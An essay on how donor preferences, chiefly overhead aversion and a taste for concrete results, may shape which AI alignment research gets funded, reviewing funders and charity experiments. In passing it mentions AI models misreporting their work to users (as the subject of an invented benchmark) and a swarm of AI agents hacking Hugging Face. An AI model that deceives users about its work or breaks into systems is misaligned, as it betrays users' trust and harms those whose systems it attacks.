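# How Donor Psychology Shapes Which Alignment Research Gets Funded

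## How alignment research is funded and what counts as a legible output

Alignment research studies how to make AI systems reliably pursue what their developers and users intend. It is one part of AI safety, which also covers the security of AI companies and the misuse and government regulation of models. The worry behind alignment research is that AI systems "could be misaligned" (Open Philanthropy, *Request for Proposals*, 2025), meaning that they might pursue the wrong goals. Open Philanthropy, which renamed itself Coefficient Giving in November 2025, is the field's largest funder.

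AI companies pay for a good deal of alignment research, and governments pay for some. Much of the rest depends on donors and foundations. Alexander Berger, Coefficient's chief executive, defends that arrangement in *Coefficient Giving's CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom* (Smith, 2026), arguing that governments will not move as fast as the technology and that one would not necessarily want the companies to regulate themselves. Berger has an interest in this argument, but the interview's example is fair. When a swarm of AI agents hacked the developer platform Hugging Face in July 2026, OpenAI called in Redwood Research, a non-profit laboratory, to help analyse the breach. Coefficient had given Redwood $36 million the previous November.

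When donors pay for research, their preferences may influence what researchers do. Experiments on charitable giving find that people dislike paying for overhead (administration, fundraising and shared infrastructure, rather than named programmes), give more when they can picture what the money will do, and get some satisfaction from giving regardless of what the gift achieves. Funders of alignment research might share these preferences and so tilt the field towards results that are easy to see and judge. Almost nobody has tested this directly, so the argument has to rely on evidence gathered for other purposes.

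### Two projects and their results

Suppose an applicant proposes a benchmark, a standardised test of what AI models can do or tend to do. It has five hundred office tasks that a model can finish sooner by misreporting its work to the user. The team writes the tasks in spring, tries them on people in summer, runs a dozen models through them in autumn and publishes a ranking by December. A funder who has never trained a model can then see which of the tested models misreports most.

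The other applicant is a theorist who wants to prove under what conditions an inspector could tell, by examining a neural network's internals, that it will keep behaving well once nobody is checking. The theorist spends the first year on definitions, most of which fail. By the third year there may be a theorem about networks far smaller than any in use. After five years there may be nothing, or a result that other people build on for a decade. In the second year, an outsider cannot tell whether the programme is slowly succeeding or stuck, and the theorist may not be able to either.

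The two applicants are invented, but both kinds of work do get funded. One grants list from Open Philanthropy includes $37,000 to SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, for improvements to AI benchmarks, and a grant to the University of Texas at Austin for research on AI safety and computational complexity theory, the mathematical study of how much computation a problem requires. Slower work can take years to attract large sums, as it did for Timaeus, a group that applies ideas from mathematics to the training of neural networks. Manifund's *Regranting in 2026* (2026) recounts that four people directed $143,000 to start Timaeus in August 2023. Timaeus grew and merged with an organisation called Resolution, and so shared in a grant of $160 million in 2026. Manifund, the platform that carried the first grant, chose this case as a success, so it shows that such growth can take three years but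 gives little evidence of how likely it is.

### What makes an output legible

A legible output is a research result that a non-specialist funder can recognise, count or check soon after the grant, such as a benchmark. A theorem proved in the third year of a grant probably doesn't qualify, even if software has verified the proof, because the funder can confirm that the theorem is correct without knowing whether it matters.

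People who argue about legibility often run together four properties that can come apart:

- **Easy to see.** A single transcript in which a model deceives its user is vivid to anyone. It gives no measurement, since one transcript cannot tell a reader how often the deception happens.
- **Easy to measure.** A researcher who studies the internals of networks can report to three decimal places how much of a network's activity a method reconstructs. Most donors could do nothing with the number.
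- **Quick to finish.** An attempt to repeat a published result may take six weeks and fail. That is useful to the dozen people who relied on the result, and nearly invisible to everyone else.
- **Important.** None of the other three properties guarantees importance, and none rules it out.

A legible output, then, isn't necessarily trivial. The research organisation METR publishes a graph of the length of software tasks that AI models can complete half the time. In Coefficient Giving's *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026), Berger cites that graph while explaining why fast AI progress has come to look like the default, so it apparently influenced the head of the field's largest funder. The same letter also describes a grant made before there was much legible output to judge. In 2019 Coefficient gave $250,000 to a student side project that became MATS, a training programme for alignment researchers.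 Its first cohort had five fellows and no permanent full-time staff. MATS now trains around 100 scholars at a time and reports that over 80% of its alumni work full-time in AI safety and security.

Legibility also depends on the reader. A grantmaker, a professional who chooses grants with other people's money, may have trained in machine learning and be able to follow a half-finished proof that the fund's donor could not. Problems, like results, can be illegible, meaning that decision-makers find it hard to see their importance or any progress on them, even if specialists think they matter. The researcher Wei Dai has argued that work on legible problems may even do harm by removing the visible reasons for caution.

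### From a donor's taste to a research agenda

The hypothesis that donor psychology shapes alignment research is really a chain of four claims:

1. Donors have preferences about how their money gets used, apart from how much good it does.
2. Funding procedures pass those preferences on, or filter them out.
3. Funders therefore select more legible projects than they otherwise would.
4. Researchers notice, and adapt what they propose.

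All four have to hold, and they call for different kinds of evidence.

Experiments can establish that participating donors have such preferences by randomly varying one feature of an appeal, such as the share that goes to overhead, and comparing the gifts. But most participants in these studies give modest sums to familiar charities, so applying the findings to a technology billionaire who funds alignment research is an inference. Testing it properly would mean running the experiment on the field's actual funders, and there are few of them.

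Longview Philanthropy, which advises large donors and runs its own funds, comes close to offering a comparison of how similar money is granted under different rules. Its public fund, the Emerging Challenges Fund, raised $1.5 million from 2,171 donors in 2025, or about $690 each. The fund supported only projects with a "legible theory of change" and a public case that would appeal to a wide range of donors. Longview's private funds, open to people giving more than $100,000, report to their donors directly, which Longview says lets it support riskier, more ambitious or confidential work. Longview's rules for the public fund therefore include a requirement based on what small donors are presumed to like, which it relaxes for large donors.

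This rule arguably doesn't support strong conclusions. It reflects what Longview believes donors like, and nobody has measured what they do like. The public fund was also tiny compared with the more than $75 million that Longview directed in 2025.

That total comes from Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026), a running digest of who funds the field, which also reports that Longview is closing the public fund. The digest also lists the Foresight Institute's call for AI projects, which closed in October 2026 and capped overhead at 10%. The cap looks like overhead aversion written into a rule. It may reflect what Foresight's donors want, or only a wish to stop universities from taking a large cut.

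How funders choose projects is harder to study, because they publish the winners but not the rejected proposals. In summer 2026, for example, grantmaking.ai, a small initiative housed at Manifund, divided $1 million among 33 projects chosen from 581 applications. Even if most of the 33 promised legible outputs, that would show a preference for legibility only if the other 548 promised them less often. A test would also need the rejected proposals, and ratings of every proposal's importance from specialists who do not know which ones won.

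Funders give researchers the information they need to adapt. Open Philanthropy's *TAIS RFP* (2025), a guide for applicants in technical AI safety, describes 21 research areas, with a star beside the favourites and a dagger beside those that face a high bar. An applicant with two ideas can see which to send. But the guide may have drawn in people who already worked on the starred topics. To show that it changed anyone's research, one would need to know what the same researchers planned beforehand, or what they would do with unconditional funding. The stars would support the hypothesis only if they clustered on legible work for reasons other than its merit.

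Better AI models could also explain the rise in legible work, without any role for donor psychology. Berger's letter credits them with making empirical safety work more tractable in early 2025. If that is right, benchmarks and demonstrations would have multiplied even if funders had no preference for them, because there was more to test. The rise by itself is therefore weak evidence that donor psychology shapes funding.

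### The funders in November 2026

The table gives Manifund's figures as of 1 November 2026, in millions of dollars. A dash means that Manifund lists no figure.

| Funder | 2025 | Expected 2026 | How it chooses grants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | 409 | 1,000 | Mostly staff research; some open calls |
| OpenAI Foundation | 0 | 250 | Staff; no application route for safety work |
| Longview Philanthropy | 60 | 200 | Advises large donors; finds most projects itself |
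| Macroscopic | 30 | 100 | Mostly staff research |
| Astralis Foundation | – | 100 | Pooled fund; takes no unsolicited requests |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | 35 | 64 | Applications; part-time evaluators use the S-process |
| Lightcone Commons | 0 | 45 | Applications; part-time evaluators advise several funders |
| AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund | 15 | 40 | About one full-time person; no open application |
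| Schmidt Sciences | 10 | 20 | Calls for proposals, mainly academic |
| BlueDot Impact | 0 | 11 | Applications; small grants, some decided in days |
| GTR AI Safety Fund | – | 10 | Applications from individuals and new organisations |
| Manifund | 6 | 8 | Public proposals; individuals with budgets decide |
| Transformative AI Fund | 1.2 | 4 | Applications; early-stage grants |
| **Total** | **566** | **1,852** | |

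In the S-process, evaluators state how much each further dollar to each applicant is worth, and software turns their answers into proposed grants.

The six funders that Manifund marks as taking general applications expect to give a combined $142 million in 2026, under 8% of the total. To get most of the money, a researcher must either fit an open call or catch the attention of someone on a funder's staff. This matters for the fourth claim in the chain because, if researchers do adapt their work, much of that would happen through conversations and guesses about what grantmakers want, which leave little trace.

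The numbers are uncertain because many are estimates from public statements and some are targets. An earlier edition of the *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026) put Longview at $350 million for 2026 by doubling six months' growth in a total on Longview's website. The current figure of $200 million comes from hiring materials that Longview has since taken down. Some money is also counted twice, because Coefficient supports BlueDot, which makes its own grants, and the Tactical Opportunities Fund gave about $2.8 million through Manifund in the first ten months of 2026.

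Not all of this money goes to alignment research. The OpenAI Foundation's programme includes biological and cyber defence, and Macroscopic's includes the welfare of AI systems. Coefficient Giving committed $351 million to technical safety, security and fieldbuilding in 2025, up from $168 million the year before, according to its *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026). Technical safety alone came to $157 million, according to Berger's letter, and that category is broader than alignment. The table also leaves out the companies' own research teams and most government money. It is best used to see who has influence over independent work, and its amounts are only a rough guide.

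### How concentrated the money is

Donor concentration is the degree to which a field's money comes from a few donors. The simplest measure is the largest funder's share. Coefficient Giving accounted for about 72% (409 / 566) of listed giving in 2025 and accounts for about 54% (1,000 / 1,852) of expected giving in 2026. Using the older figure for Longview would lower the 2026 share to just under 50%.

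The Herfindahl index takes in the other funders too. One squares each funder's share and adds up the squares:

H = s₁² + s₂² + … + s₁₃²

The index is 1 when a single funder supplies all the money and 0.1 when ten funders supply equal amounts. For 2026, Coefficient contributes 0.54², or about 0.29, and the other twelve funders together add about 0.04, for a total of 0.33. The reciprocal is about 3, so the field is about as concentrated as if three equal funders supplied all the money. On the 2025 figures the index is 0.54, equivalent to fewer than two equal funders.

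These sums treat each row as a separate source, but some rows share a donor. Coefficient's money comes mainly from Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and Cari Tuna, through their foundation Good Ventures. In 2025, the Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* named one funder, the technology investor Jaan Tallinn. Moskovitz joined in 2026, and according to Manifund he is paying for $29 million of the $63 million recommended in the main round. At its launch, Lightcone Commons listed him for about $5 million of its first round. Crediting all of Coefficient's giving to Moskovitz and Tuna, along with the $29 million and $5 million, brings their share to 1,034 / 1,852, or about 56%, with an index near 0.35.

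This calculation assumes that the couple supplies all of Coefficient's giving, and the result is sensitive to that assumption. Other donors supplied over $200 million of the more than $1 billion that Coefficient directed in 2025 across all its causes. Berger's letter does not break that sum down by cause. If other donors provide more than about $34 million of Coefficient's AI safety money in 2026, the couple's share drops back below 54%. If they provide a fifth of it, the couple's share is about 45%. Counting by donor therefore gives the higher figure only if the couple funds almost all of Coefficient's AI work.

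Other overlaps are harder to quantify. Tallinn and Schmidt Sciences both helped pay for the AI companies' joint research fund, according to the Frontier Model Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees*, so some of their money also appears under that fund's name. Chen (2026), in *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking*, suspects that much of Tallinn's and Moskovitz's wealth depends on AI. If so, a crash in AI companies could reduce the funding in several rows of the table at once.

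Grant decisions are also made by few people. Hazell (2026), in *What it's like to be an AI safety grantmaker*, guesses that 30 to 60 people in the world do this work. The charity experiments are a poor guide to such a small group because they measure averages over hundreds or thousands of givers, and a field with the equivalent of three funders need not resemble any average. Coefficient's staff could fund a great deal of slow theoretical work even if most donors preferred something else, and few others could replace that funding if the staff favoured benchmarks instead.

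The list of donors may soon change considerably. Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, floated on the stock market in November 2026. Its seven co-founders have pledged to give away 80% of their equity. Pollard (2026), in *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall*, values these pledges at $112 billion, about sixty times the total of the 2026 column. How much of that will go to alignment research is unknown, and many Anthropic employees cannot sell or give away most of their shares until spring 2027.

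## The overhead-free donation experiment

The first claim in the chain is that donors care how charities use their money, separately from how much good it does. Gneezy, Keenan and Gneezy (2014) supplied the best-known evidence in *Avoiding overhead aversion in charity*, where they asked what people dislike about overhead. Uri Gneezy, an economist at the University of California, San Diego, illustrates the question in Behavioral Scientist's *The Psychology of Overhead Aversion* with a donor who gives $1,000 to a children's charity, then boards a plane and passes the charity's chief executive in first class.

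The donor might see the executive's seat as a sign that the people running the charity are bad at their jobs or are helping themselves to its money. In that case, it shouldn't matter whose gift paid for the seat. But perhaps the donor simply hates having paid for it. Then the annoyance would go away if somebody else covered the executive's travel and the donor's whole $1,000 went to meals for children. To tell these reactions apart, the researchers kept a charity's overhead the same and changed who paid for it.

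### The laboratory study

The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Studies Detail How Operating Costs and Grim Statistics Affect Donor Behavior* (2014) describes the experiment, in which each of 449 undergraduates chose which of two charities would receive $100. One charity had no overhead. The researchers varied the other charity's overhead and whether the student's gift or another donor's money paid for it.

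According to QOSHE's *The Overhead-Free Strategy That Tripled Donations*, 49% of students chose that charity when half of each gift went on administration, and 71% chose it when another donor had already paid for the same overhead. The charity spent just as much on administration in both cases, so students who saw high overhead as a sign of waste or corruption had the same reason to avoid it in both. The gap of 22 percentage points therefore seems to come from a dislike of paying for overhead oneself.

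A later version of the choice shows a problem with this reading. In *Factors impacting effective altruism*, Chan and Feldman (2025) described two charities to 706 Americans recruited online. Of every $100 given to the first, $50 would help children and $50 would go to administration. All $100 given to the second would help children, because another donor would cover the matching administrative cost. Participants allotted 67% of their hypothetical money to the second charity. But if the other donor contributes only when a gift arrives, a gift to the second charity does help children twice as much, so someone who believed the description would choose it even if they were indifferent to overhead.

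### Forty thousand letters

The field study is less open to this objection because the outside donor's money had already arrived. A foundation that works on education bought the right to send one letter to each of 40,000 Americans who had given to similar causes in the previous five years. The researchers randomly divided them into four groups of 10,000. Every letter described a new programme costing $20,000 and asked for $20, $50 or $100.

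The control letter had no added message. The seed letter said that a private donor had already given $10,000. The matching letter said that the $10,000 would match other gifts dollar for dollar. The last letter said that it would pay all the overhead, so every dollar from the recipient would go directly to the programme. The average gifts below are calculated from the response rates and totals.

| Letter | Share who gave | Total raised | Average gift |
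|---|---|---|---|
| Control | 3.36% | $8,040 | $23.93 |
| Seed money | 4.75% | $13,220 | $27.83 |
| Matching | 4.41% | $12,210 | $27.69 |
| Overhead covered | 8.55% | $23,120 | $27.04 |

*Avoiding overhead aversion in charity* reports that the overhead letter raised 75% more than the seed letter, 89% more than the matching letter, and nearly three times as much as the control. It raised more than the other two letters about the $10,000 because far more people responded to it, though they gave no more each. More than nine in ten recipients still gave nothing, so the experiment mostly measures what brings in the occasional donor by post.

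The $10,000 was worth the same to the foundation under all three descriptions. *Are overhead costs a good guide for charitable giving?*, an IZA World of Labor article by Texas A&M University economist Jonathan Meer, points out that labelling a large gift as overhead money is only an accounting exercise, because the charity can move its other funds around. A letter recipient who realized this would have seen no difference between the seed letter and the overhead letter.

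The mailing cannot show why the overhead letter worked. Judging by Gneezy's description, it was the only one of the four letters to mention overhead, and it did so to reassure recipients. Some may have been glad that their own $20 would reach a classroom, while others may have taken the letter as a sign of a well-run charity, as Meer suggests. Cagala, Rincke and Tuset Cueva (2023) make the same criticism in *What drives overhead aversion in charity?*, noting that the laboratory study separates these two motives but the mailing does not.

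### Whether it matters who pays

The laboratory result has passed one strict test. Camerer, Dreber and colleagues (2018), in *Evaluating the replicability of social science experiments in Nature and Science*, repeated one finding from each of 21 papers. Eight failed to replicate, but the overhead result held among 427 participants whose average age was 20. The project did not repeat the mailing, which produced the striking sums, because field experiments were too expensive.

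Results were less consistent outside the student population. Charles, Sloan and Schubert (2020), in *If Someone Else Pays for Overhead, Do Donors Still Care?*, ran an online version with other adults. Giving again fell as overhead rose when donors had to pay for it. When an anonymous donor had covered all the overhead, the aversion disappeared for a charity that spent 67% on overhead but persisted for one that spent 33%. If people object only to their own money going to overhead, covering it should remove the aversion at both levels. It is hard to think of a theory of donor behavior that predicts this pattern, and it may be partly chance.

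Samahita and Lades (2021), in *The Unintended Side Effects of Regulating Charities*, asked whether donors forgive costs that a charity can't avoid. They showed 1,032 people in Ireland a series of unnamed charities and asked them to split €10 between themselves and each one. One in ten participants would have a randomly chosen decision carried out with real money. The charities differed only in how they divided donations among programmes, ordinary overhead such as salaries and fundraising, and the cost of complying with government regulation. Participants learned that no individual charity could influence the compliance cost.

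A charity that spent 80% on programmes, 10% on overhead and 10% on compliance costs received €6.89 on average. When overhead rose to 30% and programmes fell to 60%, the average gift fell 18.1% to €5.64. When compliance costs rose to 30% instead, it fell 15.1% to €5.85. The 21-cent difference between these two gifts could easily be chance. Participants hardly distinguished between overhead, which might be the charity's fault, and compliance costs, which could not be. When a government subsidy cut the charity's compliance costs from 30% back to 10%, the average gift rose to €6.92.

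Samahita and Lades suggest that overhead costs reduce the warm glow of giving, the satisfaction a donor gets from the act itself. That fits Gneezy's account, but a simpler explanation also fits the results. Participants knew only how each charity divided its money, and a euro buys a quarter less programme work when 60% of it goes to programmes than when 80% does. Cutting a gift by 15% to 18% in response is fairly sensible.

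In another part of the study, participants chose which of two charities would get €100 and could not keep the money themselves. Only 21% or 22% chose a charity that spent 60% on programmes over one that spent 80%, so participants were not merely looking for an excuse to keep the cash.

The clearest evidence against Gneezy's explanation comes from an experiment with the Protestant Church in Bavaria. In June 2016 two church districts sent their annual appeal to all adult members. Cagala and colleagues varied how the letters described the districts' arrangement for refunding fundraising costs. Some letters presented it as an improvement in the church's efficiency, others as a way to make each donation do more for the cause. The researchers used income records and past gifts to predict who would have given at least the suggested amount anyway, and called these people strongly committed.

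Strongly committed members gave 21.1% more when they read about efficiency, and the share who exceeded the suggested amount rose from 28.5% to 42.7%. The letter about the effect of their own donation made no detectable difference to their giving. Among weakly committed members, the efficiency letter had no effect, and the letter about a greater effect made them less likely to give. Cagala and colleagues think these members may have reasoned that the church needed their money less if outside money was already helping.

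This is nearly the opposite of what the education foundation mailing suggests. The two studies differ, though. The Bavarian letters concerned only fundraising costs, their recipients had a long relationship with the church, and the result depends on members having understood two short notes as the researchers intended. Even so, the 2014 explanation isn't settled. There is good evidence that people give less when overhead takes a larger share, but their reasons probably vary from one group of donors to another.

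Why donors avoid overhead matters in practice. Better information should stop donors from caring about overhead if they use it as a clue to quality, but not if they dislike paying for it personally. In that case, somebody else will have to pay for it. The main donors to alignment research have made large and repeated commitments, so they may have more in common with the strongly committed church members than with people answering a letter from a stranger. This inference is weak because it extends a finding about Bavarian parishioners to technology billionaires.

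### When the results are equal

A preference for low overhead is a bias only if it persists when the charities do equal good. Jonathan Baron and Ewa Szymanska tested this in 2011. Chan and Feldman repeated their studies with 1,403 participants as a registered report, meaning reviewers approved the plan before data collection. In two versions of the central question, both charities prevented five deaths for every $1,000, but one spent $200 of that on advertising and the other $100. Since the number of deaths prevented already reflects the advertising, participants had no reason to favour either charity. They gave the one that spent less on advertising 75% of their money in one version and 73% in the other.

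Pooling the three versions of the question, Chan and Feldman report a sizeable effect of 0.70 standard deviations from an even split (95% confidence interval 0.41 to 0.99). Most of that effect comes from the two questions about advertising. The only version that used the word "overhead" produced an effect of 0.41, which is the better figure to use for overhead itself. That version also stated that the charity saved five lives with whatever remained, asked people for the right allocation regardless of their feelings, and used a cruder scale. All three versions used hypothetical money.

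Donations also depend on whether people see charities alone or side by side. In *The evaluability bias in charitable giving*, Caviola, Faulmüller and colleagues (2014) had some people judge a single charity and others judge two together. People who saw one charity gave according to its overhead and ignored its effectiveness. Those shown an ineffective charity with low overhead gave an average of 316, while those shown an effective one with higher overhead gave 192. People who saw both favored the effective charity, giving it 294 and the ineffective one 143. People seem to use overhead as a substitute when they have nothing to compare an effectiveness figure with.

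Grantmakers usually compare applicants, which should protect them from the mistake, but only if they have an effectiveness figure to compare. They can roughly estimate who will use a benchmark, but they have no such estimate for a theory that may produce nothing for five years. In that case, the budget may be the easiest part of the application to compare. Nobody has tested whether grantmakers rely more on budgets in such cases.

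Wording can undo some of donors' aversion to overhead. Qu and Levine Daniel (2020), in *Is "overhead" a tainted word?*, asked 1,482 Americans to choose between two imaginary disaster charities. When both spent 5% on overhead, 72% chose the one that provided immediate relief. When that charity's overhead rose to 26%, its share fell to 39%. A short note that the money would build the organisation's long-term capacity raised the share to 48%, and dropping the word "overhead" while keeping the explanation raised it to 55%. Together, the two changes recovered about half of the lost share. A research group that writes "shared engineering capacity" instead of "overhead" in its budget may therefore attract more funding.

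### The starvation cycle

If donors punish overhead, charities have a reason to spend less on it than their work requires. Samahita and Lades trace the term for the resulting pattern, the "non-profit starvation cycle", to a 2009 article by Ann Gregory and Don Howard. A charity cuts its administrative spending, or reports some of it under another heading, to look efficient. Donors come to see the lower figure as normal. Other charities must then match it, and the next one to report an honest figure looks wasteful. Surveys that Qu and Levine Daniel cite are consistent with this cycle. The share of spending that American donors considered reasonable for overhead fell from 22% in 2012 to 19% in 2018.

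Meer describes how cutting overhead can harm a charity. In one case study, a charity with nobody trained in finance or accounting lost invoices, made bookkeeping errors and could not keep track of its donors. Charities now spend a smaller share of their budgets on administration, mostly because less goes to staff wages, which makes it harder to hire good people away from companies. They also commonly misreport their spending. About a quarter of American charities in one study listed accounting fees as programme spending, contrary to official instructions, and a fifth of those with over $5 million in donations reported no fundraising costs.

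Some evidence supports each step in the cycle, though Meer concedes that there is still little research on how the pressure affects charities' operations. A falling administrative share could also mean that software has made bookkeeping cheaper.

The ratio is still useful because it is quick to look up and easy to compare, while finding out what a charity achieves takes time that most donors will not spend. Donors can also use it to spot an organisation that spends nearly everything on its own staff and very little on its mission, which may well be a fraud. The BBB Wise Giving Alliance, an American watchdog, uses it in roughly this way, with a generous limit and a list of other standards. Donors also sometimes have good reason to be suspicious. Ireland had a run of charity scandals over executive pay and undeclared conflicts of interest in the years before Samahita and Lades did their study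 there.

The ratio becomes misleading when people use it to rank honest organisations. GiveWell investigates charities' effectiveness in depth, and those it recommends have had somewhat higher expense ratios than those it does not. The ratio is also an average, while a donor should want to know what the next dollar will do. Once a charity has paid its rent, an additional gift may go almost entirely to its programmes, even if a fifth of all its spending is overhead.

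### A research group's budget

No experiment has tested whether the people who fund alignment research dislike overhead. What follows is an inference from ordinary donors and hypothetical charities. A worked example can at least show which parts of a research budget this dislike would affect.

A hypothetical alignment group spends $1 million a year and has one funded project, a series of experiments on why models misreport their work.

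| Item | Cost | Would it look like overhead? |
|---|---|---|
| Computing time for the project's experiments | $230,000 | No |
| Researchers, four days a week on the project | $280,000 | No |
| Engineers running the project's experiments | $130,000 | No |
| Engineers maintaining tools for all the group's work | $130,000 | Often |
| Operations: accounts, hiring, rent, insurance | $160,000 | Yes |
| Researchers, one day a week with no assigned task | $70,000 | To some funders |

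Computing time is the item least likely to be seen as overhead, because it is invoiced and each experiment has a known price. Machines bought for general use would look different. The engineers' work is all equally necessary, but only half of their pay is assigned to a named project. Operations is overhead by any definition. An accountant would count the unassigned day as research salaries, but a funder who wants to know what each dollar will produce may see $70,000 paid for doing nothing.

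The group's overhead is therefore 16% if one counts only operations, 29% with the shared tools and 36% with the unassigned day as well. The programme share falls from 84% to 64%, although the work is the same. Samahita and Lades tested the same gap of 20 percentage points. If alignment donors responded as the Irish participants did, the choice of accounting method alone could cost the group about a sixth of a gift.

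Some funders set the limit in advance, as the Foresight Institute does with its 10% cap. That is a conventional figure, and Foresight may simply have adopted it for that reason. South Korea caps charities' administrative and fundraising costs at 10% of the money they raise, and Austria has a similar limit for some administrative costs of charities whose donors get a tax deduction. Charles and colleagues cite evidence that many government agencies allow between 0% and 10% on project grants.

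If a funder applied the same cap to the invented group's whole $1 million, it would allow $100,000 for overhead, but operations alone cost $160,000. The group could look for the other $60,000 elsewhere, or rename part of the operations manager's job "project coordination". Failing that, it could let the bookkeeper go and have a researcher do the accounts at a researcher's salary. If the funder also counted the shared tools as overhead, the gap would be $190,000, and the engineers' maintenance work would probably be cut back first.

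Gneezy and colleagues proposed having a wealthy donor pay for overhead so that other donors don't have to. At the nonprofit charity: water, a separate group of private donors already covers the running costs. In KPBS's *San Diego Study Shows How To Double Charitable Giving*, Gneezy imagines telling a $5 million donor that paying for overhead would multiply other people's gifts. Some charity leaders objected that advertising overhead-free gifts reinforces the idea that overhead is bad.

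The multiplier would add little money to alignment research. Longview's public fund raised $1.5 million for all its causes in 2025. Increasing that by 75%, the mailing's gain over the seed letter, would bring in about $1.1 million more, or roughly 0.2% of what the field's listed funders gave that year. For a research group, the only useful part of the idea is having a large funder agree to pay for operations, through either a separate grant or general support over several years.

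It is less obvious that overhead aversion would push the field towards legible outputs. A theorist needs little beyond a salary and a desk, while a team that builds benchmarks needs engineers, shared software and someone to handle payments to the people who try out the tasks. A funder who looked only at overhead might well prefer the theorist. The aversion does threaten time and equipment that nobody can assign to a project beforehand. The unassigned day is the easiest of these to give up, since the group can put those hours down to the misreporting experiments without cutting anyone's pay. The budget would look better immediately, but if the researchers then kept to what they had written, they would lose the day on which they might have noticed that a different project was worth starting.

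## Experiments on concrete details in charity appeals

Many donors read a description of a charity's work but never see its budget, and some descriptions make it much easier to picture what a gift will do. People tend to give more when they can picture this clearly, which is known as tangibility preference. If alignment donors share this preference, a benchmark has a funding advantage over a theory before anyone has compared their merits.

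### One sentence about water

The most direct evidence comes from *The donor is in the details* (Cryder, Loewenstein and Scheines, 2013). The researchers paid 119 people on the streets of an American city $2 each to take part in a short study, then let them donate any of it, or more of their own money, to Oxfam in an unmarked envelope. Some participants read that Oxfam provides a broad range of aid across the globe. Others read one example, that Oxfam ensures villagers in West Africa have clean water. Both groups read that their gift would go to one of Oxfam's greatest needs, so even the second group's donations were not reserved for water. Those who read about water gave 88 cents on average, compared with 48 cents for those who read the general description.

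The second experiment compared Oxfam with Nothing But Nets, a charity that provides bed nets against malaria. Nothing But Nets received 74 cents and Oxfam 40 cents. This comparison is less controlled, because the charities do different work and the bed-net text also promised that any donation would go directly towards a net.

In the third experiment, 197 people recruited online said how much they would give to Oxfam if asked. One group read only a general description. A second group also read that Oxfam provides access to clean water, and a third read the same text with "bottled" in place of "clean". The researchers had found beforehand that people think bottled water does less good. Mentioning clean water raised the average hypothetical gift from $7.54 to $10.25. The average was only $6.95 when the text mentioned bottled water, though participants found it just as easy to picture.

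The intervals below are calculated from the published averages and test statistics.

| Comparison | Concrete | General | Difference (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oxfam's water project, real money | $0.88 | $0.48 | $0.40 ($0.02 to $0.78) |
| Bed nets against Oxfam, real money | $0.74 | $0.40 | $0.34 ($0.00 to $0.68) |
| Clean water, hypothetical | $10.25 | $7.54 | $2.71 ($0.19 to $5.23) |
| Bottled water, hypothetical | $6.95 | $7.54 | −$0.59 (−$3.13 to $1.95) |

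The first three intervals run from almost no effect to a very large one. Even if the true effects were as large as the measured ones, experiments this small would reach statistical significance only about half the time, and all three would reach it about one time in seven. Either the researchers had some luck or there are weaker, unpublished results. The researchers also excluded eight unusually large gifts, six of them from the bed-net experiment, which reduced its sample from 94 people to 88. Four of those six gifts had gone to the nets, so the exclusions alone did not create the gap, but removing large gifts reduces noise and makes significance easier to reach.

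### From a picture to a gift

Cryder and colleagues propose that the details work in steps:

details → easier to imagine the use → greater perceived impact → larger gift

A person who reads about a village well can imagine what the money will do, so they believe their gift will make more of a difference, and they give more. Sympathy is a weaker explanation for the larger gifts. It also rose in the first two experiments, but it did little to predict gifts once the researchers accounted for perceived impact.

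An earlier manuscript of *The Donor Is in the Details*, by Cryder, Loewenstein and Scheines, uses path models to test the steps in the first two experiments. A path model is a set of assumed causal arrows, which implies that certain correlations should be zero. For example, if imagination affects giving only through perceived impact, then among people who expect the same impact, those who can picture the project better should give no more than the rest. Software searched for models that fitted the data and found two. Their p-values were 0.55 and 0.32 in the first experiment, and 0.19 and 0.14 in the second. In this kind of test, a high p-value means that the data do not contradict the model.

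The two models differ in the middle of the chain. In one, imagining the project raises its perceived impact, as the theory requires, while in the other, perceived impact makes the project easier to imagine. The search produced the first model when run on both datasets together, but Cryder and colleagues acknowledge that neither dataset alone can settle the direction. With around a hundred people in each, many wrong models would probably have fit the data acceptably too.

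Another difficulty is that participants rated the impact of their gift after deciding how much to give, and someone who has just decided to give away a dollar has a reason to believe it will do some good. The published paper checks for this by testing the reverse order, in which details affect gifts and gifts then affect perceived impact. In the bed-net experiment, perceived impact accounted for about 60% of the effect of details on gifts, while gifts accounted for about 16% of the effect of details on perceived impact. These figures favour the proposed order, but the two routes did not differ significantly in strength. The measure of impact was also weak. It consisted of two questions, and in each experiment the details significantly changed the answers to only one of them, a different one each time.

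The bottled water comparison is better evidence for the last step because the researchers varied the expected impact instead of only asking about it. Clean and bottled water both scored 4.6 out of 7 for vividness, but clean water scored 5.6 for impact and bottled water scored 5.1. Vivid details did not raise gifts unless they also showed that the donation would do something worthwhile. The word "bottled" may have put some people off for other reasons, such as the plastic.

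*Mental Imagery, Impact, and Affect*, a separate test of the mechanism, supports the first step but not the rest. It varied whether the people in need were identifiable and found that this affected donations through mental imagery and then sympathy. Details about people may therefore work differently from details about projects.

### A named child is a different claim

Cryder and colleagues described their finding as related to the identifiable victim effect, the tendency to help one particular person more than a statistical group with the same need. The standard example is Jessica, a small child who fell down a well in Texas in 1987 and received over $700,000 from the public.

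*Sympathy and callousness* (Small, Loewenstein and Slovic, 2007) reports the best-known experiment. The researchers gave people at a university $5 and asked for donations to Save the Children. Those who saw a picture and a short description of one girl gave $2.83 on average, while those who read statistics about food shortages gave $1.17. In a later experiment in the same paper, the averages were $2.38 for the girl, $1.14 for the statistics and $1.43 for both together.

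Larger studies have not reproduced this. Maier and colleagues repeated the research in 2024 and found no effect, according to FORRT's *Sympathy and callousness*, an entry in an online atlas of replications. They estimated that identifiability explained 0% of the variation in giving, with an upper limit of 0.3%. Also in 2024, Majumder and colleagues repeated a 2005 experiment by Tehila Kogut and Ilana Ritov in which identifying a sick child raised contributions when there was one child but not when there were eight. The new version was completed by 2,003 Americans, of whom 1,835 were included in the results. FORRT's *The "identified victim" effect* reports that they were no more willing to contribute to a single identified child than to a single unidentified one. However, participants could offer at most an imaginary $5 and many offered all of it, which may have hidden a small difference.

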